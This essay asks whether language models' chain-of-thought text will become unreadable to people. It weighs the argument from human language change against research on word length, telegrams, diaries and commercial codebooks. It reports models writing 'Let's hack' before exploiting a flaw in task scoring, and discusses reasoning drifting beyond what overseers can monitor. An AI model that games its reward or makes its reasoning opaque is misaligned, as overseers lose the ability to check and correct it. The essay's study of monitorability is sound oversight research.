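# What research on efficiency and language change predicts for machine reasoning text

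## Machine reasoning text and the argument from language change

Reasoning models are language models that write intermediate text, usually called the chain of thought, before they give an answer. This text can run to thousands of words, and people read it to learn what a model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, describes models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in the scoring of their task. Such checks work only while the text stays readable. Some observers expect it to become unreadable, by analogy with human language. When people need to be brief and their readers already know most of what they mean, they produce telegrams, private notes and professional jargon that strangers cannot follow.

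Reasoning text can vary widely in readability. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) shows a model called R1-Zero working on an equation with nested square roots and writing partway through, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The tone is odd, but anyone can follow it. Nicholas Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* (January 2026) opens with a passage from OpenAI's model o3, known for its unusual vocabulary, which includes the words "but we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The words are all English, but an outside reader can't make sense of them together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a more recent and milder example, describing the reasoning text of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon.

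### Why models write before they answer

Andresen uses long multiplication to illustrate the benefit of writing. Hardly anyone can work out 8,734 × 6,892 in their head. On paper, it takes four easy products (17,468, 786,060, 6,987,200 and 52,404,000) and one addition. The person writes down each product, so they don't have to remember it while working out the next.

Language models face a similar limit because of how they are built. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, the computation for each piece of text passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a higher layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes something down and then takes that text as input. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the reasoning text. They also hold that people can understand this text by default, because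 models learn from human writing first and pick up its patterns. This second claim does not follow from the architecture, which requires the information to pass through text but not to be in English. They grant that a model could use familiar words with quite different meanings.

The amount of reasoning a model has to write out also changes over time. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that recent frontier models can do more without writing any steps. The paper distinguishes text that omits what a reader needs from text that includes it in a form people cannot easily understand. The argument from language change is about the second problem, but the two are easily confused because a very short text may have either.

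The length of a model's text is measured in tokens, the units in which the model reads and writes. A token is often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rare one. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average for English at about three-quarters of a word. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) notes that "trumpet" is a single token, while "flugelhorn" takes four ("fl", "ug", "el", "horn"). The number of tokens in a word therefore depends at least as much on how common the word is as on how many letters it has, so a model need not economize in the same way as a telegraph clerk. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even though the user does not see them in the answer, which means that long reasoning costs money.

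### How training treats the text

Two training methods treat reasoning text very differently. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect problems with worked reasoning and answers, then train the model to reproduce those examples. A model that reaches the right answer through strange phrases still scores badly, because it assigned too little probability to the wording in the example.

Reinforcement learning on answers needs only problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes its own reasoning and an answer, and it earns a reward if the answer is right. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, set the difference out formally. For a problem x with correct answer y, training raises the probability

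π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Here z is a possible reasoning text, π(z | x) is the probability that the model writes it, and π(y | x, z) is the probability that the model then gives the correct answer. The sum runs over all possible texts. A clear derivation and a string of odd words count equally if they lead to the correct answer equally often.

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero in nearly this pure form. The reward covered correct answers and a format rule that required the reasoning to appear between two tags. The team skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. The model produced 16 attempts at every problem, and the algorithm scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and only correctness counts,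 each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable, including any that contributed nothing. The model's single-attempt accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning text grew longer throughout training, and the team also reported poor readability and a tendency to mix English with Chinese.

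Developers can add a length penalty, which reduces the reward for longer reasoning text. R1-Zero's reward had no such penalty, but according to *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, DeepSeek used one for its later model V3.2.

### The argument from shortening

With these terms in hand, the argument from language change runs as follows.

1. People who use a language under some cost, whether of effort, time or money, shorten what they say.
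2. Shortening stops where the intended reader could no longer recover the meaning.
3. Outsiders, who lack the knowledge that the intended reader brings, lose the meaning first.
4. Training puts a cost on the length of reasoning text.
5. The only reader whose understanding affects the reward is the model itself.

Therefore people will become unable to understand reasoning text, even if the model can use it perfectly well.

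Premises 1 to 3 are generalisations about human language that linguists can test on human data. Premises 4 and 5 describe training. Premise 2 connects the two groups. It describes a constraint that, among people, comes from the listener or reader, who has to understand the message. If premise 5 is right, the constraint still applies in training, but no person imposes it.

Premise 4 is less secure than it looks. Andresen supports it by saying that tokens cost money and that training will reinforce shorter paths to the same answer. But computing costs affect the reward only if a developer includes them, and R1-Zero's outputs grew longer during training, which had no such term. A length penalty can also reduce the number of steps written out without making the wording terse. Andresen himself describes the saving as more silent computation before each token and fewer visible steps. The result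 could be three plain sentences instead of thirty, which would give a reader less information but still be legible.

The premises also don't establish the size of the gap between the shortest text the model can use and the shortest text a person can follow. The conclusion requires a sizeable gap and enough pressure to shorten the text past the point where a person can follow it. If plain but clipped English is already close to the shortest text the model can use, shortening will make it only a little harder for outsiders to follow.

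### Drift that saves nothing

A different argument, that anything left unconstrained will drift, leads to much the same conclusion without relying on economy. If the reward doesn't depend on the wording of the reasoning, the wording may drift over a long training run, with nothing to bring it back. Korbak and colleagues have a related worry that training on answers lacks a constraint present in earlier methods, where nearly all the pressure on a model came from text that people had written or judged.

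*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists efficiency and language change separately among six possible causes of strange reasoning text. Under "New Better Language", odd words survive because they help the model reach answers more compactly or efficiently. Under "Natural Drift", the text changes in something like a random walk. 1a3orn compares this to the speech of people isolated on a small island for four centuries, which would probably change without becoming any better suited to the island.

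Deleting strange words should hurt performance a good deal if the words are useful, but penalising them should not hurt it at all if they are left over from random drift. 1a3orn believes that such penalties do reduce performance somewhat, and so doubts that drift is the complete explanation. The o3 excerpt is awkward evidence for the argument from shortening, since it contains "disclaim" twice in a row and repeating a word saves no tokens. One commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* makes this point about o3 in general, and thinks its wording more likely changed slowly because nothing rewarded a humanlike style.

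The drift argument also has a weakness in its claim that "nothing" prevents drift. The formula that DeepSeek-AI used to train R1-Zero included a small penalty for departing from a reference copy of the model. This constrained drift only loosely, because the team replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Sullivan and Koller, who give the drift argument its most formal statement, also say that training on answers allows drift but does not in itself cause it.

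### Andresen's essay

The best-known statement of the case is Andresen's essay, which draws on both arguments without separating them. Its central example is a sentence from the Old English version of Boethius's *Consolation of Philosophy*, a translation traditionally credited to King Alfred: "Gesælig bið se mon ðe mæg geseon ðone hlutran æwelm ðæs hehstan goodes." It means that a man is happy if he can see the clear fountain of the highest good. Andresen sets later English translations beside it, the latest from 1973. He observes that every generation in between understood its parents and its children, yet Alfred and a modern reader could not understand each other.

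Andresen gives two reasons for the change. The first is economy of effort. Alfred's sentence has three forms of "the": *se* marks the subject, *ðone* the object and *ðæs* possession. Nouns and adjectives had similar endings, mostly on unstressed syllables. Speakers mumbled these endings, and by the early 1300s most of the case distinctions had disappeared. Andresen sees the same habit in "gonna" for "going to". The second reason is that people come to need words for different things. *Gesælig* once meant something like blessed and fortunate. As religious ideas of fortune lost their place in daily life, the word came to mean "innocent", then "pitiable", and eventually became the modern "silly".

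Andresen says that listeners limit both forces. Changes that would break comprehension do not survive, and speakers compensate for some losses. When word endings no longer showed who bit whom, English speakers came to rely on a fixed word order. This is a historical version of premise 2, and he thinks it explains why the change took a thousand years. Reasoning text, he argues, has no such protection: "Chain-of-Thought has no children. No merchants. No lovers." The correctness of an answer does not depend on whether a person can follow the text, so he expects reasoning text to change faster.

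The Old English example supports some parts of the argument better than others. The lost endings fit the argument from shortening well, since dropping them saved effort but threatened comprehension, which was then repaired. The history of "silly" does not fit, because nobody saved effort when its meaning changed from "blessed" to "foolish". Old English also became opaque to us even though listeners were checking at every step, because their checking only kept neighbours intelligible to one another. Andresen infers that without this check, the loss of intelligibility must be worse. That follows only if the forces behind the change also operate in training. For mumbling, this is far from obvious, because a model has no unstressed syllables to slur and saves nothing on a token unless it leaves the token out.

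Andresen himself reports exceptions. He finds the reasoning text of OpenAI's releases after o3 progressively easier to read, which he takes as a sign of deliberate correction. He describes the reasoning text of Anthropic's and Google's models as largely plain English "for now".

### Objections from Language Hat

Language Hat's *On Thinkish*, a post on a linguistics blog, brought the essay a different readership. The post's title borrows an online nickname for o3's writing style. Its 25 comments often digress, but none disputes the account of Old English or the claim that training penalizes length, so premises 2 and 4 are not directly challenged. The objections are mainly about whether the comparison can apply to something like a model.

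The blog's host found much of the essay interesting but complains that Andresen writes as if AI were a conscious agent that acts on purpose. The complaint applies to premise 1, that speakers economise because speaking takes effort, and to premise 5, which refers to a reader's understanding. Neither premise needs a conscious agent. A length penalty makes shorter texts more probable even if nothing is trying to save effort, and "understanding" in premise 5 need only mean that the text raises the chance of a correct answer. The complaint does hold against Andresen's picture of a model choosing words for its own convenience, which he uses when he compares o3 to speakers of Llanito, the mixture of Spanish and English he knew from growing up near Gibraltar.

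One commenter objected to the comparison with Llanito, arguing that picking the handiest word from either language presumes competence in at least one other language, and that there is no evidence that language models are competent in the cognition people acquire along with language. This objection bears on premise 3. Outsiders struggle to understand Llanito because its speakers share two languages and much of local life. If a model has no comparable knowledge, its strange text may not be an insiders' code, and the human cases would be of little help in predicting its behaviour.

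Other readers offered full or partial support for the essay. One remembered a four-year-old near Santander, with a Spanish father and an English mother, who asked for "pan con butter" because "butter" was shorter and easier to say than "mantequilla". This is an example of premise 1, and because her parents spoke those languages, she ran no risk of reaching the limit in premise 2. Another described speakers of Spanglish as using whichever word comes to mind first. That word need not be the shortest, so mixed language alone does not show a pressure towards shorter words. A third defended the essay by noting that people say computers "play" chess without supposing that a machine has a human player's inner states, and argued that outward likeness is enough to justify the word.

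The most radical objection came from a commenter who said that reasoning text is only a sorting of words that mean nothing to the model. If so, premise 5 fails because the text has no reader, and premise 2 doesn't apply to models because there is no meaning to recover. The argument from shortening would then lose its support, but the drift argument would still stand, since nothing would constrain how words with no function change. People could therefore still lose the ability to read the text. Researchers can test part of the objection by altering a model's reasoning text and checking whether its answer changes. Andresen cites 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues in which models sometimes ignored such damage and still answered correctly. Because this happened only sometimes, the result is compatible with both sides. On tasks too long for a model to complete without writing, the architecture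 makes the model depend on the text, whatever its words may mean.

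## What makes a language efficient

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument from shortening describe two competing forces. Speakers and writers want to save effort, and their audience needs to recover the meaning. Linguists combine the two in the notion of efficiency, which Meylan and Griffiths (2021) define in *The Challenges of Large-Scale, Web-Based Language Datasets* as getting a message across with the least effort for speaker and listener. By this definition, a message can be inefficient because it is so short that the listener has to ask what it meant, or because it is long and spells out what the listener already knew.

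The forces compete because short forms are scarce. An alphabet of 26 letters allows 26 one-letter words, 676 two-letter words and 17,576 three-letter words, and people can't pronounce most of them. Speakers can't shorten every word without making many meanings share a form, so they do best by keeping the short forms for the meanings they need most often.

### Short forms for common messages

An example from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, shows how much this saves. Suppose a weather station sends one of four reports each day as a string of binary digits, or bits.

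| Report | Probability | Fixed-length code | Fitted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 00 | 0 |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 01 | 10 |
| Rain | 1/8 | 10 | 110 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 11 | 111 |

Every report takes 2 bits in the fixed-length code. The fitted code takes, on average,

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits

The receiver needs no gaps between reports, because no codeword is the beginning of another. The string 0100110 can only mean sun, cloud, sun, rain. In the fitted code, a report with probability p has a codeword of length −log₂ p, and no other decodable code has a shorter average length for these four probabilities.

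The fitted code suits only this climate. At a station where half the days were snowy, a quarter rainy, an eighth sunny and an eighth cloudy, the same code would average 2.625 bits per report, more than the fixed-length code.

In 1935 the linguist George Kingsley Zipf claimed that ordinary vocabularies resemble a fitted code. Zipf's law of abbreviation holds that the more often people use a word, the shorter it tends to be:

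length(w) ∝ −log p(w)

Here p(w) is the word's share of all the words in running text. Levshina (2022), in *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length*, contrasts short, common words such as "it", "go" and "nice" with longer, rarer ones such as "entity", "locomote" and "agreeable", and cites a test that found the correlation between frequency and length in all 986 languages studied, from 80 families. *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (2023) reports that the law also holds in speech, in 46 languages, with word length measured by duration.

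Words in real languages are still longer than they need to be. *How (Non-)Optimal is the Lexicon?* (2021) describes the lexicon as clearly not fully optimised for economy, and examines how rules of sound, spelling and word-building keep words from being shorter. The extra length helps readers recover from errors, so someone who sees the misprint "informtion" knows at once which word the writer meant. A writer can therefore shorten ordinary English somewhat before any reader loses the meaning.

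### Surprisal and a steady flow of information

Overall frequency ignores context. "Birthday" is not an especially common word, but anyone who has just heard "happy" is half expecting it. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context c:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | c)

A word that the listener expects with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one expected with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. At probability 0.95, surprisal falls to about 0.07 bits, so the listener learns almost nothing from the word.

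The hypothesis of uniform information density holds that speakers try to keep the flow of information roughly constant. In one version of it, the steady rate is as close as possible to the channel capacity C, the highest rate at which the listener can still decode the message reliably:

surprisal(w) / length(w) ≈ C

Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths* that speaking below capacity takes more time than necessary, while speaking above it causes the listener to make mistakes or need a repetition. If capacity is 2 bits per letter, a word carrying 8 bits should have four letters. Eight letters would waste effort, and two would pack 4 bits into each letter, more than the listener can handle.

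This is a quantitative form of premise 2, and it also predicts that people will shorten words where they are predictable. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2013), in *Information content versus word length in natural language*, describe an experiment in which people chose between forms such as "chimp" and "chimpanzee". They preferred the short form when the context made the word predictable and the long form when it did not. Similarly, in written and spoken English, "don't" is more frequent relative to "do not" in predictive contexts.

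### Why outsiders lose the meaning first

The probabilities in these formulas depend on who is listening. Suppose a foreman writes a two-letter code on a job sheet, and the code could refer to any of four machines. A mechanic who knows which machine broke down that morning gives the right reading a probability of 0.95. A visitor has no reason to prefer any of the four, so gives it 0.25. The surprisal of the right reading is 0.07 bits for the mechanic and 2 bits for the visitor.

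The foreman left out nearly 2 bits of information because the mechanic already knew them. The note is efficient for the mechanic, its intended reader, and fails about one time in twenty. The visitor, relying on the same two letters, will be wrong three times in four.

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that every efficient communication system will be ambiguous when context is informative about meaning. A sender who spells out what the context already supplies wastes effort. This supports premise 3, because an efficient writer first omits what only insiders can restore.

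It also means that length is a poor guide to opacity. If someone tells the visitor about the breakdown, the two-letter code becomes clear without getting any longer, while a full page of in-house names could still baffle the same visitor. A text is opaque because insiders and outsiders expect different things, and shortening it does harm only where the shorter version relies on expectations that outsiders don't share. A writer who drops only what any English speaker could fill in saves effort without making the text harder for outsiders to understand.

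### The dispute over word length

If speakers adjust to predictability in each sentence, the habit might eventually reshape the vocabulary. A word that usually turns up in predictable places would often be clipped or slurred, and new learners might pick up the reduced form as the normal one. Its length should then depend on its average surprisal over all N occurrences, rather than on its frequency:

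I(w) = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log₂ p(w | cᵢ)

*Word lengths are optimized for efficient communication* (Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson, 2011) compared average surprisal and frequency as predictors of word length, using large collections of web text in 11 European languages. Average surprisal was the better predictor in 10 of them. The finding was influential because it suggested that word lengths across whole vocabularies are adapted to how easily listeners can guess each word.

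The 2011 finding that surprisal predicts word length better than frequency does has not held up well. Meylan and Griffiths examined the word lists behind it and found many strings that did not belong to the language, such as "hahaha" in the English list and "however" in the Spanish one. The original analysis had also stripped accents, which merged pairs like Spanish *si* ("if") and *sí* ("yes"). After they restored the accents and kept only dictionary words, the result held only in English and French. In Czech, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Swedish, frequency was the better predictor. The stray strings were mostly short and predictable but rare, so including them had inflated the correlation with surprisal and weakened the one with frequency.

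Koplenig, Kupietz and Wolfer (2022), in *Testing the Relationship between Word Length, Frequency, and Predictability*, repeated the test on about 43 billion words of German. Frequency predicted word length better than surprisal in every version of the analysis that used the 25,000 most common words, although surprisal did better in some versions with much longer word lists. With frequency held constant, the time people took to say a word had effectively no relation to its predictability.

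Levshina looked beyond Europe's major languages and got mixed results. Frequency was the better predictor in Finnish and Hungarian. Surprisal given the previous word did better in Indonesian, and surprisal given the next word did better in Arabic, Spanish and Turkish. Levshina attributes the differences largely to the order and endings of words in noun phrases, so the better predictor may depend on a language's grammar as much as on any general pressure for efficiency.

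Pimentel and colleagues also found a problem in the theory, which is that setting word length by average surprisal does not minimise the cost that uniform information density implies. In their example, a word has a surprisal of 2 bits in ten contexts and 24 bits in an eleventh, all equally likely. The average is 4 bits, so with a capacity of 2 bits per letter the 2011 formula gives the word two letters. In the eleventh context, each letter must then carry 12 bits. If cost is the squared distance from capacity, the two-letter word has an average cost of 10, while a seven-letter word has an average cost of about 2.9.

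Their corrected formula gives more weight to rare, surprising uses, but the results still didn't support the hypothesis. Across 13 languages, frequency still predicted length best overall, and better language models made the surprisal-based predictions worse. The comparison may favour frequency somewhat, because the derivation of the surprisal predictions leaves out more of the constraints on real words. Even so, *The optimality of word lengths* (Petrini et al., 2026) describes the proposed law as weaker than Zipf's and not supported in all the languages tested.

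The dispute is about the stock of words, not how people choose among them. Pimentel and colleagues point out that speakers can still lengthen or shorten a word as they say it, and that earlier work has linked surprisal to spoken duration. The dispute also doesn't affect the "chimp" experiment. Premise 2 requires only the weaker claim that people consider their audience when they shorten a particular message.

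### The monkey at the typewriter

An older objection goes deeper, because it questions whether the law of abbreviation has anything to do with effort. The psychologist George Miller set it out in a four-page note. Miller (1957), in *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence*, imagines a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random, never pressing the space bar twice in a row. With 26 letters and a probability of 0.18 for the space bar, any particular word of i letters has the probability

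p = 0.18 × 0.82^(i−1) / 26^i

In Miller's example of a monkey typing at random, each extra letter makes a word about 32 times rarer. The monkey's short words are therefore its most frequent, even though it isn't trying to save effort or communicate. Miller was mainly addressing another of Zipf's laws, which describes how frequency falls from the most common word to the rarest, but the same derivation also links length to frequency.

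Ferrer-i-Cancho and Moscoso del Prado Martín (2012) extended the argument to surprisal in *Information content versus word length in random typing*. They proved that in random typing, the average information content of words increases linearly with their length. Finding this linear relationship in a real language therefore does not prove that its speakers have optimised anything.

Piantadosi and colleagues made two main replies in their 2013 paper. The first was that random typing cannot explain their central finding, because in random typing a word's frequency and its average surprisal are the same quantity, so neither could predict length better than the other. This was a good answer in 2013, but it is much weaker now that the re-analyses have cast doubt on the finding itself.

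The second reply has held up better. People know whole words and choose them for their meaning, rather than arriving at them by chance one letter at a time. Once a speaker has memorised a word, its length doesn't mathematically have to depend on how often it is used. A language could have a ten-letter word for "the", and we still need to explain why real languages don't.

Miller himself noted, citing the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, that the monkey's output is an optimal code given its constraints, since it uses every possible string of letters. People use only a small fraction of these strings, and he suggested that the resulting redundancy protects them against errors. A language that resembles the monkey's output may therefore still be efficient. *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* takes a more direct approach, comparing real vocabularies with a different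 random baseline. It found that word lengths were systematically below chance, whether measured in characters or in time.

Still, a correlation in existing vocabularies can't show what caused it. For that, researchers need to add and remove the pressures themselves.

### Two long names and one short one

In *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017) used a language of three words. Their 124 online participants learned names for two plant-like alien objects, one of which appeared 24 times in training and the other 8 times. Each object had its own seven-letter name, "zopekil" or "zopudon", but half the time it appeared with the short name "zop", which both objects shared.

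Participants were then tested by naming the objects again, at the same three-to-one ratio, choosing the long or the short name each time. The researchers varied two pressures independently.

- **Time pressure.** Participants had to hold down the mouse button while the name appeared letter by letter, at 1.2 seconds a letter. "Zop" took 3.6 seconds and a long name 8.4. Without this pressure, names went through instantly.
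- **Accuracy pressure.** A partner saw only the name and had to pick the right object, and both players then learned whether the choice was correct. Without this pressure, participants played alone and nobody read the names.

Under time pressure alone, the fastest player won a bonus. Under both pressures, the bonus went to the pair that combined the quickest time with the most correct choices. The percentages below are calculated from Kanwal and colleagues' regression coefficients and describe a typical participant in the second half of the test.

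| Condition | "Zop" for the frequent object | "Zop" for the rare object |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pressure | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy only | under 1% | under 1% |
| Time only | 98% | 98% |
| Both pressures | 89% | 13% |

Participants under accuracy pressure alone had no reason to risk the ambiguous short name and almost never used it. Those under time pressure alone used it for both objects, so the names no longer distinguished them. Only the two pressures together reliably produced Zipf's pattern, a short name for the common object and a long one for the rare object. This pattern averages 4 letters per name (3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 7) and still distinguishes the objects, whereas using only the long names takes 7. Participants under neither pressure showed a mild version of the same pattern and were generally reluctant to be ambiguous, even though nobody was reading.

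With both pressures in place, players shortened the name for the frequent object over the course of the game but kept the long name for the rare one, because shortening that too would have risked confusion. If people simply shortened whatever they repeated, both names should have become shorter at a similar rate.

Of the 40 participants in the combined condition whose choices the paper breaks down, about 14 did not settle on the best solution, and a few used "zop" consistently for the rare object. Kanwal and colleagues suspect that early success with the "wrong" name became a habit that was hard to break, because switching mid-game would have caused mistakes. People under pressure to be efficient can end up with a code that works but isn't the shortest available.

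This is the best evidence for premises 1 and 2, because the researchers created the pressures and watched the behaviour change. The setting was very simple, though. Participants could only choose between two ready-made names, and every partner had gone through the same training. The experiment also included no outsiders. Someone who knew both long names but not their frequencies or a pair's habits would have to guess which one "zop" was short for.

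Such abbreviations need not stay private, because they exclude people only while those people have no chance to learn them. Kanwal and colleagues mention "bus" from "omnibus", "wig" from "periwig" and "pub" from "public house". Few people now recognise these as shortened words, but they confuse nobody because new speakers learn the short form directly.

### What counts as cost

Premise 1 holds only if long messages carry some penalty for the sender. When long names carried no penalty, participants used them. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) describes how neural networks that invent their own code even favour long messages until researchers penalise length. Premise 2 holds only if the sender has a reason to be understood. In the time-only condition, nobody had to understand the names, and participants shortened them as far as they could.

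The length of a form depends on the medium. The formula for the law of abbreviation works for any unit, and *On the physical origin of linguistic laws and lognormality in speech* applies it to duration, phonemes and characters. But a form that is short in one unit may be long in another. For example, "www" has nine fewer letters than "World Wide Web" but takes nine syllables to say instead of three. Brevity may also not bring the same benefit in every medium. *When iconicity stands in the way of abbreviation* reports no Zipfian effect for figurative signals, which resemble the things they stand for.

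Language models process text in tokens, which don't always correspond to words. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measures a language's fertility, the number of tokens in a text divided by its number of words. A language's premium is its fertility divided by that of English. At a premium of 2, a speaker needs twice as many tokens as an English speaker to express the same meaning, even if the words look short on the page.

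Clipping a common English word to two or three letters would save a person some typing, but it would save a model nothing if the word is already a single token. If the clipped form is unusual enough to split into several tokens, the model would use more tokens than before. A model can save tokens by replacing a rare word like "flugelhorn" or by leaving words out. The strong evidence that people clip frequent words is therefore of little help in predicting what a length penalty would do to reasoning text. A closer human parallel would be a medium that charges by the word.

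## Telegrams, headlines and notes to oneself

Early telegraph companies charged by the word. *Compression, Correction, Confidentiality, and Comprehension* (Bellovin, 2009) gives the price of a transatlantic telegram in 1866 as $100 for twenty words. Suppose a cotton merchant has news that year for a partner named Harris. The table shows the news in full, as a telegram, as a telegram coded with an invented codebook, and as a note the merchant might write in a diary.

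| Version | Text | Words | What a stranger needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | The ship has arrived at Liverpool with the cotton, and I will sell it on Monday unless you object. | 19 | English |
| Telegram | Ship arrived Liverpool with cotton. Will sell Monday unless you object. | 11 | English and a little context |
| Coded telegram | Hyacinth lantern | 2 | The codebook |
| Diary line | L'pool in. Mon unless H. | 5 | The merchant |

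At $5 a word, the full sentence would cost $95, the telegram $55 and the coded telegram $10.

In the plain telegram, the merchant saves money by following rules for leaving out words, so anyone who reads English can restore them from grammar and context. The coded telegram depends on a book in which "hyacinth" stands for the ship's arrival with the cotton and "lantern" for the planned sale. Even a schoolchild could recover the whole message with the book, but an expert on the cotton trade could not do so without it. The diary line is private shorthand. A stranger could read it only if the merchant explained that "in" means a ship has docked and that H is Harris.

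The diary line is more than twice as long as the coded telegram, yet no book will ever explain it.

### What a telegram leaves out

The merchant's telegram drops eight words and keeps the other eleven in their original order. It drops the article "the" twice and the prepositions "at" and "on", which the place name and the day make obvious. The other four are the auxiliary "has", the conjunction "and", the subject "I" and the object "it". Headline writers also drop forms of "be" that link a subject to its description, so "The minister is ill" becomes "Minister ill".

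Most of these words have very low surprisal. After "arrived" and before "Liverpool", a reader expects "at" or "in", and it hardly matters which. But some short, common words are unsafe to drop. Without "will", "Sell Monday unless you object" reads as an order to Harris. Without "with", "arrived Liverpool cotton" leaves it unclear how the ship and the cotton are related. "Not" is as short as "the", but dropping it would reverse a message. Telegraphic English therefore keeps its nouns, main verbs, numbers and negatives, along with the few small words needed to show how the others are related.

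Even careful omission can create ambiguity. In a well-known textbook example, the telegram "Ship sails today" could mean that a ship is leaving or that someone should send off some sails. Adding "the" would remove the ambiguity, giving either "The ship sails today" or "Ship the sails today". A passenger would immediately understand the first meaning and a sailmaker the second, but a stranger who found the telegram could not tell which was intended. The stranger could still see both readings, and would need only one more fact about the recipient to choose between them.

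Zwicky and Zwicky (1981), in *Telegraphic registers in written English*, treat telegraphic styles as registers in which economy is a major factor, and relate the forms of each to its setting and uses. The words left out vary by register. Recipes drop objects ("bring to the boil"), headlines drop articles and diaries drop subjects.

### Why some obvious words stay

Haegeman (2013), in *The syntax of registers*, finds that writers in these registers keep some words that a reader could recover and delete some that a reader could not.

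Writers have to keep some words that readers could easily guess. The easiest subject to guess in a diary is "I", and Sylvia Plath left it out when she began an entry "Dreamt that I picked up a New Yorker". The "I" before "picked" is just as easy to guess, but it can't be left out. Harry Truman wrote of his annual message, "It was good if I do say it myself", where the "I" is required even though "myself" already shows who is speaking. A recipe can leave out the object in "bring to the boil", but the "it" in "before you drain it" must stay because that clause has its own subject.

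Writers also drop words that readers can't recover. In the headline "Man orders wife to shoot sister", the missing word before "sister" could be "his" or "her". The headline "Beverly Hills housewife finds rare gold coin" omits an article before "Beverly" and another before "rare". An editor may omit both or keep only the first, but may not keep only the second. The two articles are equally easy to guess, so ease of guessing can't explain the difference.

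Haegeman concludes that grammar restricts these omissions. In the diaries she describes, a subject can disappear from a main clause but not from an embedded clause or a question, so "When will see her again?" is ungrammatical even in a diary. The subject can still be dropped after an opening phrase of time or place, as in Plath's "This morning woke to get a letter", but not after an object placed first, which rules out "This book, didn't like".

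The rules differ from those of languages such as Italian, whose speakers normally leave out subject pronouns. An Italian verb ending identifies the subject, so *parla inglese* can only be about a third person. The verb in "Am reading" also identifies its subject, but the one in Plath's "Couldn't even read" doesn't. Italian speakers can also omit subjects in questions and embedded clauses, where English diarists don't. *Notes on Register Variation and Subject Ellipsis in Coordination* (Bailey, Haegeman and Hornsby, 2023) found that neither the Italian pattern nor the dropping of a sentence's topic could account for missing subjects in the second of two joined clauses in abbreviated English. Dropped objects are more restricted than dropped subjects. According to *Object drop and article drop in reduced written register* (2018), a dropped subject can be of any person and can even be the empty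 "it" of "it is raining", whereas a dropped object must be third person and have a meaning.

For a reader, these restrictions work as a guide to where the gaps are. Someone who meets a verb with no subject at the start of a diary sentence knows that a subject is missing and has only a few candidates to consider. The writer is the default but not a safe bet. Haegeman cites a count by Tabea Ihsane of 30 pages of Virginia Woolf's diary for 1940, which found 111 omitted subjects:

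| Omitted subject | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| I | 53 | 48% |
| We | 17 | 15% |
| He, she or it | 36 | 32% |
| They | 5 | 5% |

A reader who supplied "I" for every missing subject would be wrong more often than right. Readers can instead rely on the convention that a diarist may drop "I" without preparation but may drop "she" only after making clear whom the entry is about. When Woolf wrote "has thrown her wedding ring into the cauldron too", she had already named the woman, Origo, at the start of the passage, so a stranger could tell from the text who was meant.

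These conventions can loosen. Haegeman-De Pauw and Ihsane found that some recent British diaries drop subjects in embedded clauses, and that these diaries also seem to omit other pronouns more freely. The two researchers suggest that diary style has dialects. A reader used to Woolf might need a few pages to adjust to one of these diaries, but wouldn't need the author's help.

A diary's main reader is usually its author, who could in principle write in any way. But Woolf, Plath and Truman followed rules they shared with other writers of English, and strangers can read their diaries decades later. Writing for oneself therefore does not by itself make a text hard for others to understand. Nor does the clipped style of some of DeepSeek's reasoning text, so far as it consists of omissions like those in the diaries.

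### How the tariff shaped the codes

Leaving words out can shorten a message only so far. The merchant's telegram could lose perhaps one more word before it stopped making sense, and it would still cost $50. Codebooks shortened messages further by replacing a whole phrase with one word. Bellovin's *Financial Cryptography in the Telegraph Era* dates the first telegraph codebook to 1845 and the peak of codebook use to the 1920s. Before the telegraph, navies signalling with flags and operators of optical semaphore lines had also used codes, because both methods were slow.

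Many codebooks served a single trade, so they were fitted codes like the one in the weather-station example. A codebook for cotton merchants can use one word for the arrival of a cotton ship. A banker using the same book would rarely need that word and would have to spell out most of a banking message.

The Federal Reserve's codebook of 1921 shows how such messages looked. "Hypocrisy" stood for the President, "Hypnotism" for Congress and "Ignoramus" for the United States of America. These are ordinary English words, so a telegram that contained them would have looked like bad prose to anyone without the book. Only the new meanings made it opaque, and it would have stayed opaque even if the sender had put back every article and preposition.

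Secrecy was a secondary purpose of the codes. Operators could read every telegram they handled, so a code they did not know gave some privacy, but anyone who obtained the code book could read the message. Senders who needed more protection added a secret number to the number of the code entry and sent the code word listed at the total. With a key of 777, for example, a sender who wanted entry 4,213 would send the word for entry 4,990, and the recipient would subtract 777 to find the original entry. Totals above the last entry wrapped round to the beginning of the book.

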